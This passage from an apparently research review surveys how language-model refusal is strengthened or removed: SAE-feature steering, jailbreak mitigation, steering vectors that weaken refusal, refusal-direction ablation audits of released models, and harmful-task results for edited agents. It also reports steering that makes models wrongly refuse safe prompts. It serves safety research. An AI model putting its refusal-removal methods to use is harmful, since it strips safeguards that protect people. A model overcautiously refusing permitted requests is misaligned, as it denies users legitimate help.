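Steering towards refusal is another test of how precisely SAE features isolate refusal. If they isolate it well, increasing their activity should make a model refuse harmful requests without changing much else.

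O'Brien and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to steer Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the features that were active while the model refused a single harmful request, amplified each one, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusal. In their main experiment, they held this feature at a fixed high level, with a milder and a stronger setting. They also tried telling the model to consider safety.

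| Measure | Unmodified | Safety instruction | Milder steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of attacks spread over several messages | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K score | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

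Steering made the model much harder to attack, but it also lowered the model's general ability and made it refuse many safe prompts. At the stronger setting, the model's MMLU score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and it chose option C far more often than any other. The safety instruction did slightly better than steering against attacks spread over several messages and barely affected the test scores. But on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, it raised refusals of safe prompts from 21.6 to 55.2 per cent, a higher rate than at either steering setting.

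The researchers found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the ability tests, so excessive refusal does not explain the lower scores. When they amplified a feature that made the model talk about philosophy, the scores could fall even further. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature so strongly, whether or not it concerns safety. Steering Llama 3.1 8B produced a similar trade-off. The steered model refused 80.0 per cent of unsafe WildGuard prompts, up from 59.8 per cent, but its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1.

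In a direct comparison in Phi-3 Mini, amplifying the two most promising features together was not clearly better than amplifying one. But O'Brien and colleagues set both features to the same level of activity, which they note may not be the best choice.

The researchers also tested the pair of features against nonsense suffixes optimised to make the model comply. With gentle steering, the attacks' success rate fell from 53.8 per cent to between 3.3 and 13.0 per cent, while MMLU scores fell by 3 to 7 points. This is a much better trade-off than in the main experiment, but there was no single-feature result for comparison. The improvement could be due to gentler steering and an easier attack, since the suffixes were optimised against the unsteered model, rather than to the second feature.

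### Selected sets as a defence

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, obtained better results with larger sets. They compared each model's activations on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. They used a statistical test to select features that the jailbreak consistently strengthened or weakened, and their defence then shifted those features back by a multiple of their average change.

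They compared the SAE method with dense steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Dense steering shifts the whole activation by its average change, without an SAE. The SAE method gave a better balance of safety and general ability in all four models. It preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

The team had selected features using only five types of jailbreak, but the defence also worked better than dense steering on seven other types and on an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the model's answers. However, as safety rose, the models became steadily worse at following instructions. A fine-tuning method also reached a higher maximum level of safety in three of the four models.

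A selected set of features may seem a more complicated intervention than dense steering, but at run time it isn't. Let x̂ be the SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, and let Δᵢ be the average change for feature i, whose direction is dᵢ. Shifting the selected features, rebuilding the activation and adding back the reconstruction error gives

x′ = (x̂ + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ,

with the sum running over the selected features. The reconstruction cancels out, and the final sum is the same for every token. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that adding this single vector gives the same result as running the SAE, apart from negligible rounding errors, and takes far less time.

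Even with hundreds of features, the defence is therefore ordinary vector addition. The SAE's contribution is to help choose the vector. If the team had kept every feature, and the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, the result would have been the average change in the dense activations. Selecting features discards the parts of that average which don't change consistently. (This equivalence doesn't apply to switching features off, because the amount removed then depends on how active each feature is on the current token.)

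The team's further tests on Llama support this account. The balance between safety and ability worsened when they ranked features only by the size of the change, or when they compared whole prompts instead of just the words of the harmful request. With both simplifications, the method became the SAE equivalent of dense steering and made the model safe but not very useful. Restricting the comparison to the words of the request didn't help dense steering, so the benefit seems to depend on both the SAE and the selection.

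For each permitted loss of ability, the team reported the setting with the highest safety. This weakens the comparison a little, because the SAE method has two parameters to adjust, the number of features and the strength, while dense steering has only the strength. The team therefore had more chances to find a good result with the SAE method, though this seems unlikely to explain an advantage on every model and on unfamiliar attacks.

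The dense vector also differed from the usual refusal direction because it came from harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, rather than from harmful and harmless requests. The study shows that selecting features can improve this vector, but not that feature sets steer refusal better than the refusal direction does.

### Why the two defences had different costs

O'Brien and colleagues held one feature at a fixed high level on every token, even when it would normally be inactive. Assogba and colleagues shifted many features, each in proportion to a change they had measured. They found that a good defence often needs tens to hundreds of features, and suggest that earlier attempts did badly because they used only a few.

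The number of features steered is one possible explanation, but the studies differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues found their candidate features from one refused request, whereas the later team used 2,020 pairs of prompts. The later SAEs also had more features, between about 65,000 and 131,000 compared with 24,576, which may have allowed finer distinctions. The aims differed as well, since O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in general and the later team tried to undo the effect of a jailbreak.

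The tests on Llama suggest that careful selection matters, and the result for the philosophy feature suggests that steering strongly along a single feature is harmful in itself. Spreading a change over many features may help mainly by avoiding this. An experiment to separate these causes would need to vary the number of features while keeping the model, SAE, selection method, and length of the combined vector the same.

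## Experiments with random and harmless-seeming steering vectors

Researchers chose the feature sets described so far for their effect on refusal, but steering can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Adding a random vector, or one meant to make a model more agreeable or better at formatting, sometimes makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. If many kinds of vectors weaken refusal, a combination of several directions may work partly because of the size of the combined vector rather than the directions in it.

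### Random vectors and SAE features

Korznikov and colleagues added random vectors to the activations of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. According to the February 2026 version of their paper, this raised the rate of harmful compliance from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent. The first version gave a range of 2 to 27 per cent.

The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The team tested 1,000 random vectors and 1,000 SAE features on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and both averaged 4.6 per cent compliance. The first version had reported that SAE features produced 2 to 4 percentage points more compliance than random vectors on a single request. The equal averages over 100 requests suggest that, on this model, directions with a recognisable meaning are no more dangerous than random ones.

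Individual features varied widely around the average. Of the 1,000 SAE features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request, and the most effective broke it on 35. If each feature had the same independent 4.6 per cent chance on every request, about 991 would have broken refusal at least once, and hardly any would have done so on more than a dozen requests. Some features are therefore much more harmful than others, but it is hard to tell which from their labels, because the most effective ones were labelled as ordinary business and technical concepts.

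The paper gives two different counts of the features that broke at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. Its first version also gave 668, so the caption is probably out of date.

The judge that labeled answers as harmful was another language model. The team had humans review 100 answers it had called harmful, and they disagreed with it on six. Most of the reported successes are therefore real, although this check can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed. The team looked for effective settings on one request before running the larger tests, so the averages may overstate the effect of an arbitrary amount of steering.

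In Winninger's control, removing random directions had no effect on most models. The results above are compatible with this because adding a random vector can move an activation much further than removing a random direction can.

The features also generalised poorly. A feature that made the model comply with a harmful request in one category, such as fraud, was often barely more likely than any other feature to do so in a different category. Random vectors behaved the same way. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that screening features for safety in advance is practically infeasible, because a feature that seems safe on one set of requests may still make the model comply with others.

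### Pooling weak vectors

Combining 20 individually weak random vectors into a single vector raised compliance about fourfold on average. Compliance rose from 5.7 to 63.4 per cent on one model but fell on another. The team tuned the steering strength for this test, which may account for some of the gain. They did not compare the combined vector with ablation of the refusal direction, so it is unclear from this test whether combining vectors is stronger or weaker than a targeted intervention.

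It is surprising that averaging the vectors works at all. If each vector makes the model answer a different odd mix of requests it would normally refuse, we might expect the average to work on very few. One possible explanation is that the vectors share a small component, though this is an idealised reading that the paper does not test.

Suppose that each of n vectors has length one and a cosine similarity of s with some shared direction, and that the vectors are otherwise unrelated. Averaging them leaves the shared component at s. The unrelated parts point in different directions and mostly cancel, so their combined length falls from √(1 − s²) to √((1 − s²)/n). The cosine similarity between the average and the shared direction is therefore

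s√n / √(1 + (n − 1)s²).

With 20 vectors and s = 0.1, the average has a cosine of about 0.41 with the shared direction. A value of 0.1 is high for random vectors, because Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. Selecting vectors that break refusal might raise this to 0.03, and the average of 20 would then have a cosine of 0.13. At the same steering strength, the average would still push more than four times as far along the shared direction as a single selected vector.

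On this reading, pooling recovers a single refusal direction, with its sign reversed, instead of adding 20 separate effects. The pooled vector would be a rough estimate of that direction, found by trial and error. Nearly all of each single vector would be unrelated to the shared direction, which would also explain why single vectors generalise so badly. On the model where pooling lowered compliance, the vectors may have broken refusal for reasons specific to the request used to select them, so averaging them kept little of use.

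If this reading is correct, pooled vectors made from separate batches should resemble one another more than random vectors do. An average of random vectors not selected for breaking refusal should also work no better than a single random vector.

Averaging may also help explain why studies seem to disagree about how far the effects of steering spread. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B to write insecure code and used the average change in its activations as a steering vector. Adding it to the original model raised the rate of coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, even though the vector came from a single narrow task. Cao, Lou and colleagues contrast this result with the poor generalisation that Korznikov and colleagues found.

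The vector from Cao and colleagues, however, is an average over 6,000 prompts, so it keeps the changes that fine-tuning made consistently across them. The fine-tuning also made the model itself more willing to give harmful answers, and the vector may carry that change. There is no comparable reason to expect a single SAE feature to affect refusal in general.

### Vectors for character traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* examines nine vectors of a kind developers might use, for traits including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and a tendency to hallucinate. The researchers made each vector by taking the difference in mean activations between multiple-choice answers that showed the trait and answers that lacked it. They steered six models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters) and gave them the JailbreakBench requests, both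 as written and reworded with two simple attack templates.

The largest changes in attack success rate were a rise of 57 percentage points and a fall of 50. Changes of this size came from steering combined with an attack template. On plain requests, the change was typically less than 15 points, and the average across traits and settings was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. With one of the templates, the average for Qwen2.5 14B was 20.6 points. Trait vectors therefore seem to do most of their damage by making weak attacks stronger. (The paper's opening illustration is hard to square with this. It has steering alone raising the success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 4 to 42 per cent.)

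As might be expected, steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful. But the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them less successful.

Subtracting the vectors roughly reversed their effects. This is good evidence against general damage as the cause, because damage should weaken refusal whether the vectors are added or subtracted. The answers also remained readable, with fewer than 5 per cent incomprehensible in 99.8 per cent of the tests. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests fell with the self-awareness vector and rose sharply with the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, so these two vectors seem to change how readily the model refuses requests in general.

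The paper also reports that steering barely affected general ability, but its evidence is doubtful. Each of the four Qwen models scored exactly the same on TriviaQA, a factual quiz, under all six steering settings as it did without steering. A vector strong enough to change many refusals should change at least a few quiz answers, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

### Vectors for compliance and formatting

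Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, consider a developer who steers a model to make it more useful and then offers it to the public. An attacker can only type prompts, but the developer's steering has already made the model easier to attack.

The team tested two vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and the other to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both had the intended effect. On Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18 to 1 per cent, and the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 69 to 81 per cent.

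The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers on the 400 prompts in the full HarmBench set from 2 to 38.5 per cent, while the model refused just two fewer harmless requests in every 100. (An appendix to the paper gives a slightly smaller rise, from 4 to 36 per cent.) The team made this vector by using only harmless instructions to compute a direction that separates refusing answers from complying ones, then reversing its sign. The vector is therefore related to refusal and close to a targeted intervention. The result mainly shows that a refusal direction learned from harmless data also works on harmful requests.

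The JSON vector is a better test of untargeted steering because its purpose is unrelated to refusal. It raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 11.5 per cent on plain requests. Under an automated attack that keeps rewriting the prompt, the rate rose from 77 per cent to 88.75 per cent with the JSON vector and 95 per cent with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks also did better with JSON steering, but only by two and three prompts out of 50 (4 and 6 points).

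Xiong and colleagues also measured refusal directly on SorryBench, a collection of requests that models should decline. They used two judges, a general refusal classifier and a model trained for this benchmark.

| Model | Judge | Unmodified | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | General classifier | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Benchmark's judge | 90% | 83% | 86% |
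| Llama 3 8B | General classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Benchmark's judge | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | General classifier | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Benchmark's judge | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Both judges measured lower refusal with every vector, but the size of the drop differed between them. Even for unmodified Llama 3 8B, one judge measured a refusal rate of 25 per cent and the other 86 per cent. With JSON steering, the benchmark's judge measured drops of 3 to 5 points. The general classifier measured larger drops of 10 and 15 points, perhaps partly because it missed refusals written in an unusual format.

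Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors make harmful requests look harmless to the model. They plotted Llama 3 8B's activations in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance steering moved 60.8 per cent of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2 per cent. But compliance steering lowered this model's refusal rate by 56 points, as scored by the benchmark's judge, while JSON steering lowered it by only 3. Movement across the line therefore can't explain the difference in refusals. They also caution that the plot is only illustrative.

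Their other explanation fits the JSON vector better. Steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where refusal training also has much of its effect. A model that starts with a bracket instead of an apology may then continue answering. Asking an unsteered model for JSON in the prompt would be a useful control, since it would show whether the format alone has this effect.

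In a preliminary test on Llama 3 8B, the team made a different compliance vector from a mixture of harmless requests with complying answers and harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, the model gave harmful answers to 5 per cent of plain requests and 76 per cent of those under the rewriting attack, close to the unsteered model's 4 and 73 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2 per cent to 1, but there were few mistaken refusals to remove. Gemma, which refused 18 per cent of harmless requests, would have been a harder test of whether a vector can reduce mistaken refusals without reducing warranted ones.

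### The dispute over the refusal direction

Korznikov and colleagues do not think these vectors weaken refusal mainly by pushing against the refusal direction. They compared the 30 most harmful SAE features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. The seven features they list range from −0.022 to 0.024, about as expected for random directions. They suggest that steering interferes with the model's non-linear processing in a more complicated way.

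*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. With one attack template, the more a trait vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it lowered attack success. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such pattern with that template, but did with the other template and on plain requests. Each correlation comes from only nine vectors, but the pattern is consistent.

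The researchers then used directional ablation to remove the refusal direction from the steering vectors instead of the model's activations, which left the model's own refusal signal in place. Although a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety very well, removing that overlap typically reduced the average effect by only 15 to 25 per cent. If the overlap were the whole cause, all nine vectors should have had the same effect after the ablation.

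The paper's two possible explanations are that the steering vector also overlaps with other refusal directions, and that later layers turn what remains of the vector into a push along the original refusal direction. A third possibility is that only one direction matters but the usual method estimates it badly.

The third possibility can account for both numbers. Suppose that refusal depends on the component along a direction w, and that the estimated refusal direction r̂ has a cosine of c with w. Suppose also that each trait vector contains some amount k of w, with the rest at right angles to both w and r̂. Its overlap with r̂ is then kc, so overlap predicts the effect perfectly. But removing r̂ from the vector reduces its component along w only from k to k(1 − c²). A reduction of 20 per cent requires c² = 0.2, or a cosine of about 0.45. A fairly poor estimate of the direction could therefore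 predict the effects well and still repair very little. (This too is an idealisation, since real trait vectors also differ in other ways.)

If that is right, removing a better-chosen direction should work much better. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a similar result. Its method searches for a direction to remove from a steering vector, while requiring that the vector keep its intended effect and cause few mistaken refusals. Removing a single direction found this way restored safety, including against types of attack not used in the search, with little loss of usefulness.

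However, this doesn't establish that refusal has only one dimension, because any correction to a fixed steering vector amounts to subtracting a single vector, even if the steering affected several refusal directions. The evidence for a single direction would be stronger if subtracting the same one corrected steering vectors for many different traits.

The near-zero cosines that Korznikov and colleagues found are compatible with this. If r̂ has a cosine of only 0.45 with w, a vector at right angles to r̂ can still have a cosine of up to 0.89 with w. Even a small overlap with w could matter, because the size of the push also depends on the steering vector's length. If a harmful feature had a cosine of 0.03 with w, its cosine with r̂ would change by only about 0.013, too little to notice among the random variation. A pooled vector would be a more sensitive test than single features, because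 averaging removes much of that variation.

The two studies also examined different models and different kinds of vector, so each finding could be correct for its own kind of vector. Trait vectors overlap with the refusal direction by varying amounts, which can help explain why some weaken refusal and others strengthen it. If nearly all SAE features have almost no overlap with that direction, something else must determine which ones do the most harm.

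To decide between the explanations, researchers could steer a model while holding the component of its activations along the refusal direction at its unsteered value in every later layer. If the model went back to refusing, the steering vector must have worked by lowering that component, whatever the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction where it was added. If the model still complied, they could repeat the test with an optimised direction, and then with the span of several refusal directions. They would need to test SAE features, random vectors and trait vectors on the same models, and include a control that holds an equally prominent but unrelated component fixed.

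An easier test is to subtract each vector instead of adding it. If a vector lowers a refusal signal, subtracting it should strengthen refusal, as it did with the trait vectors. A vector that works by disruption should weaken refusal whether it is added or subtracted. Researchers would have to run this test on requests that the model only sometimes refuses, because it already refuses almost all plainly harmful ones.

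If holding a single component fixed restored refusal in every case, random steering, trait steering and pooling would all be indirect ways of performing the targeted intervention. If restoring refusal required holding several components fixed, that would be unusually good evidence for additional refusal directions, since nobody designed the random and trait vectors to affect refusal.

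## Audits of released models

The researchers in the earlier sections mostly wanted to learn how refusal works and chose models that suited that purpose. Auditors instead apply existing methods to many released models to learn which ones keep refusing. Their findings so far conflict. Models that keep refusing under one method often stop under another, and in the most careful audit, repeating a run could change the conclusion.

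### Older and newer releases

Young's comparison of removal methods covers ten models in five pairs. Each pair has an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart. Young wanted to test a claim by the creator of one removal method that removing directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. That method is an optimised edit, which adjusts the weights, without estimating a direction, until the model processes harmful prompts much as it processes harmless ones. Young applied it to all ten models alongside the direction-based edits.

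The table shows the change in refusal rate on the 972 harmful prompts from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. A positive figure means the newer model refused more prompts.

| Release pair | Unedited models | Direction-based edits, average | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
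| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small (2024), Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The two Qwen pairs were the only ones in which both kinds of edit left more refusal in the newer model. If removal were becoming harder in general, this would have happened in every pair. Young's criterion was stricter and required an increase with every method. None of the four larger pairs met it, and the small Qwen pair met it at first but not when Young repeated the searches. These results support the conclusion that removal has not become uniformly harder.

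The OLMo pair fits the claim best. The two unedited models refused almost equally often, but after direction-based removal the newer one, Olmo 3.1, refused far more often than the older one. The optimised edit removed most refusal from both, leaving 13.3 per cent in the older model and 10.8 per cent in the newer. Olmo 3.1's resistance to direction-based removal therefore does not extend to all edits.

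One explanation Young considers is that removed directions partly return to the residual stream, but correcting for this only reduced the rise with the refined direction from 61 to 57 points. In a study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, training on more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made removing a single vector less effective. The same may have happened in Olmo 3.1, which could also explain the result, but Young did not measure this. The judge is another possible source of error, because the same organisation developed it and both OLMo models. However, the rise was similar, at 32 points, with a second judge.

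In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused 17.9 points more than the older one before editing and about as often afterwards, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. A tester who looked only at the edited models would miss the larger drop, and one who looked only at the unedited models would expect the newer one to be safer after an attack.

### Prompts, repeated runs and reasoning

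The Gemma result depends on where the prompts came from. Young took 772 prompts from four public collections and compiled the other 200, which ask for malicious code. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public prompts. The unedited models differed in the same directions, but the gap on the code requests was smaller (27 points). An auditor could therefore report that the newer Gemma was much harder to edit based on the code requests, or slightly easier based on the public prompts.

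Each of these verdicts rests on only a few runs. For the larger models, Young ran one search per model and method, so each figure for the optimised edit is the difference between two single runs. Such differences can be unreliable. For the small Qwen pair, the first two runs with the optimised edit gave a 14.2-point rise, but a repeat of both runs gave a rise of exactly zero.

Young used those repeats to set a 26-point threshold, above which a change is too large to attribute to chance. The larger pairs have 16 measured changes, one for each pair and method, and 5 of them exceed this threshold. Averaging the three direction-based methods cancels some of the variation and lowers the threshold to about 15 points. OLMo's 37-point rise is well above that, but the rises for the larger Qwen pair and Gemma are not.

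This calculation assumes that chance variation is the same size at every level of refusal. Ten repeated searches are too few to tell whether it is instead smaller near 0 and 100 per cent and larger in between. If it is, OLMo's rise is the only change in the table's last two columns that still exceeds chance variation, and only if the repeats did not greatly underestimate that variation.

Removal may still be getting harder on average. Across the four larger pairs, the average rise after direction-based removal was 12.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −13.9 to +39.5, which is compatible with a large increase in difficulty or a moderate decrease. More runs would narrow the uncertainty about each pair and need only modest computing time, since a direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one graphics processor and a search for the optimised edit took 81. But four pairs would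 still not be a good sample of all releases. The paired models also differ in size, architecture and training, so even a precise estimate of the difference between them would not show that newer safety training caused it.

Young tested every model with its reasoning switched off. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that writing out a chain of thought before answering disrupts simple steering of refusal in reasoning models. The newer models in both Qwen pairs can reason in this way, so their refusal may be harder to remove in normal use than it was in the audit.

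### When an edit fails

After removal of the ordinary refusal direction, Gemma 4 31B still refused about 90 per cent of the prompts. In Young's search, every version of this edit that brought refusal on the development prompts below 98 per cent changed harmless answers by at least thirty times the permitted limit. The optimised edit, however, left the model refusing only 0.6 per cent of the prompts, the lowest figure in the study. An auditor who had tried only the ordinary direction would have judged this model the most resistant of the ten.

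An audit may not find the most effective edit. Young also tested eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. The refusal rate for Qwen3.8 27B was 1.4 per cent with the published edit and 14.0 per cent with Young's. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the rates were 0.7 and 10.8 per cent. The four published models' answers to harmless prompts differed more from the originals' than those of Young's edits did, but their average scores on the ability tests were within a point of the originals'. The refusal that remains after an audit is thus an upper bound on what would remain after a more determined attack. An audit can prove that a model is vulnerable, but it may also miss a vulnerability because its search was limited.

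### Eight models and two methods

*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. It estimated a vector for compliance with harmful requests in two ways and added it to the models' activations. One method, which Winninger also used, trains a classifier on labelled prompts. The other finds the main direction in which paired prompts differ, without using labels. For each model, the team adjusted the steering strength on ten requests and then tested the steered model on 100 more. The table gives the share of those 100 that it answered.

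| Model | Classifier-based vector | Vector found without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Both methods overcame refusal in both Llama models and in the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models. Only GPT-oss 120B resisted both. The team found no steering strength at which it complied, because weaker steering left it refusing most requests and stronger steering turned its answers into gibberish. They call the model robust but don't identify a cause.

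Three other models resisted one method but not the other. With the more successful method for each model, seven of the eight answered between 55 and 94 per cent of the requests. Apart from GPT-oss 120B, the models vary much less on this measure than they do in either column.

In their summary, Agarwal and colleagues describe the larger Qwen and Phi models as more susceptible than the smaller ones. The Qwen results support this under both methods, but the Phi results support it only with the classifier-based vector and contradict it with the other. Size has no consistent effect across the four families, because the larger Llama model was also more susceptible under both methods, while the larger GPT-oss model was far less susceptible than the smaller one. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that the classifier-based method usually does better because it steers more of the network. It did better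 on four models and worse on three, and the two methods also differ in how they find the vector, so the comparison can't establish that explanation.

Grok-4 both wrote the test requests and judged the answers, though the team filtered the requests by hand. The team also asked GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the answers, but both refused. The judge had a separate category for gibberish, so incoherent answers should not have inflated the success rates.

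### Does the safety training explain the differences?

For *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), researchers applied one direction-based procedure to 24 open models and looked for properties that predicted how far refusal would fall. The strongest predictor was the method of safety training:

- Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave the most susceptible models. Their refusal rates fell by a median of about 30 points.
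- Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or by a mixture of the two methods, typically lost 20 to 25 points.
- Refusal fell by only 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers against one another. All the Qwen3 models belong here.
- Mistral Small and Mistral Large, whose developer has not disclosed the details of their reinforcement learning, lost less than 1 point.

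These figures don't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of a developer's other choices. The "undisclosed" group, for example, consists of two models, both from Mistral. Training method also doesn't explain all the variation, since refusal fell by about 48 points in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 13 points in a 27-billion-parameter one with the same kind of training.

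A fall in percentage points also depends on the model's initial refusal rate. A model that refuses 10 per cent of requests can't lose more than 10 points, however easy it is to edit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), another audit of refusal in several models, notes that ablation reveals little about two SmolLM2 models because they refused only 6 and 48 per cent of harmful requests before any intervention.

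The other audits conflict with some of these rankings. Young removed nearly all refusal from two versions of Mistral Small. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen3 32B answered up to 82 per cent of harmful requests. Given these results, we can't assume that resistance is a fixed property of a model or its training. They don't refute the 24-model audit, however, because the model versions, prompts and attacks differ.

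Varying the training within one model is a better way to isolate its effect. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compares versions of a small SmolLM2 model pretrained with different kinds of safety data. Under identical settings for removing refusal, the versions that combined several kinds of data kept refusing most harmful requests, while the ordinary SmolLM2 and some of the simpler versions lost much of their refusal. Training can therefore change how much refusal remains after a given edit. For comparison, the researchers also edited two widely used models, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3, and both refused much less afterwards.

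### Refusal in agents

The audits so far scored single answers in a chat. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, although people increasingly use the same models as agents, which carry out tasks over several steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line.

In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from models in four open-weight families and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The models refused 29 to 85 per cent of the tasks before the edit and 0 to 3 per cent after it. The edited models largely kept their general knowledge, tool-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures. Three of the four families also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which text that the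 agent reads contains hidden instructions.

GPT-oss 120B, which resisted both methods in the eight-model audit, completed 73 per cent of harmful tasks after it was edited. The two findings are not strictly contradictory, because the studies used different interventions and tasks, and the model may refuse less readily as an agent than in a chat. Still, the results make it unlikely that the model's refusal training withstands activation attacks in general. Agarwal and colleagues' attempts may have ended in gibberish because they added a vector, which can push activations to values the model never normally produces.

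Task completion can reveal damage to a model's abilities that single-answer tests miss. A chat model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, whereas an agent has to plan the steps, call the right tools and use the results to complete a task. The refusal rate alone is less informative because *AgentHarm* (2024) instructs its judge to count a response as a refusal only if it contains nothing else, so an agent that did part of the work and then declined would not count as refusing.

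Agents also start from a lower level of refusal. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) reports a small early test in which the unedited model refused all 28 harmful requests in a chat. When it had tools, it refused only 7 and completed 18. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals and other failures to 2 in total. Much of the agent's weakness therefore predated the edit.

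Steering can also reverse refusals that occur partway through a task. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) collected steps at which command-line agents had refused and steered the models in the unsafe direction. One model took the harmful action at all 16 of its steps, and Gemma 2 9B did so at 63 per cent of its 27 steps. The samples are small and include only steps where the agent had refused, so they don't indicate how often whole tasks would succeed.

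*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), by contrast, found that ablation made Qwen3 14B less dangerous as an agent. Across 200 harmful prompts, the share that led to an unsafe tool call fell from 46.0 to 23.5 per cent, mainly because the model called tools on 37 per cent of prompts instead of 59. When it did call a tool, the call was unsafe 64 per cent of the time, down from 78. The edited model may have answered in text where it would previously have acted, or the edit may have damaged its ability to use tools. Fewer refusals in text need not lead to more harmful actions, so an audit has to measure both.

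### Diffusion and state-space models

Nearly all this work concerns transformers that generate text one token at a time. Researchers have found similar refusal directions in other kinds of models, but have tested only a few.

A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in tokens at many positions over several rounds. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested three such models and found that a single direction largely controlled refusal. Ablating it bypassed refusal much more effectively than the prompt-based and optimised text attacks they tried. Two models almost always refused harmful requests before ablation, but the third refused much less often, so its result is weaker evidence.

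Diffusion language models read the whole prompt at once, so even the formatting tokens before the request yielded a good direction. In an ordinary language model, those tokens carry no information about the request, because it comes later. Directions transferred well between English and Chinese within one diffusion model, but not reliably from a diffusion model to Llama 3 8B.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, had more success in transferring a direction between architectures. They studied Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention and passes information along in a continually updated state. They ran the same prompts through Falcon-Mamba and a transformer, fitted a map between the two sets of activations, and used it to transfer the transformer's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba. Removing the transferred direction made Falcon-Mamba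 comply about as often as removing its own refusal direction did. Removing a random direction transferred with the same map had far less effect.

A flexible map might have constructed Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction regardless of what the transformer contained, so the researchers repeated the test with a map that could only rotate the space. The direction still worked. The effect also appeared in a hybrid of the two architectures and, more weakly, in a recurrent model. The transfer from the diffusion model may have failed where this one succeeded because this one fitted a map first, and two models can represent the same thing along different axes.

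### Closed models

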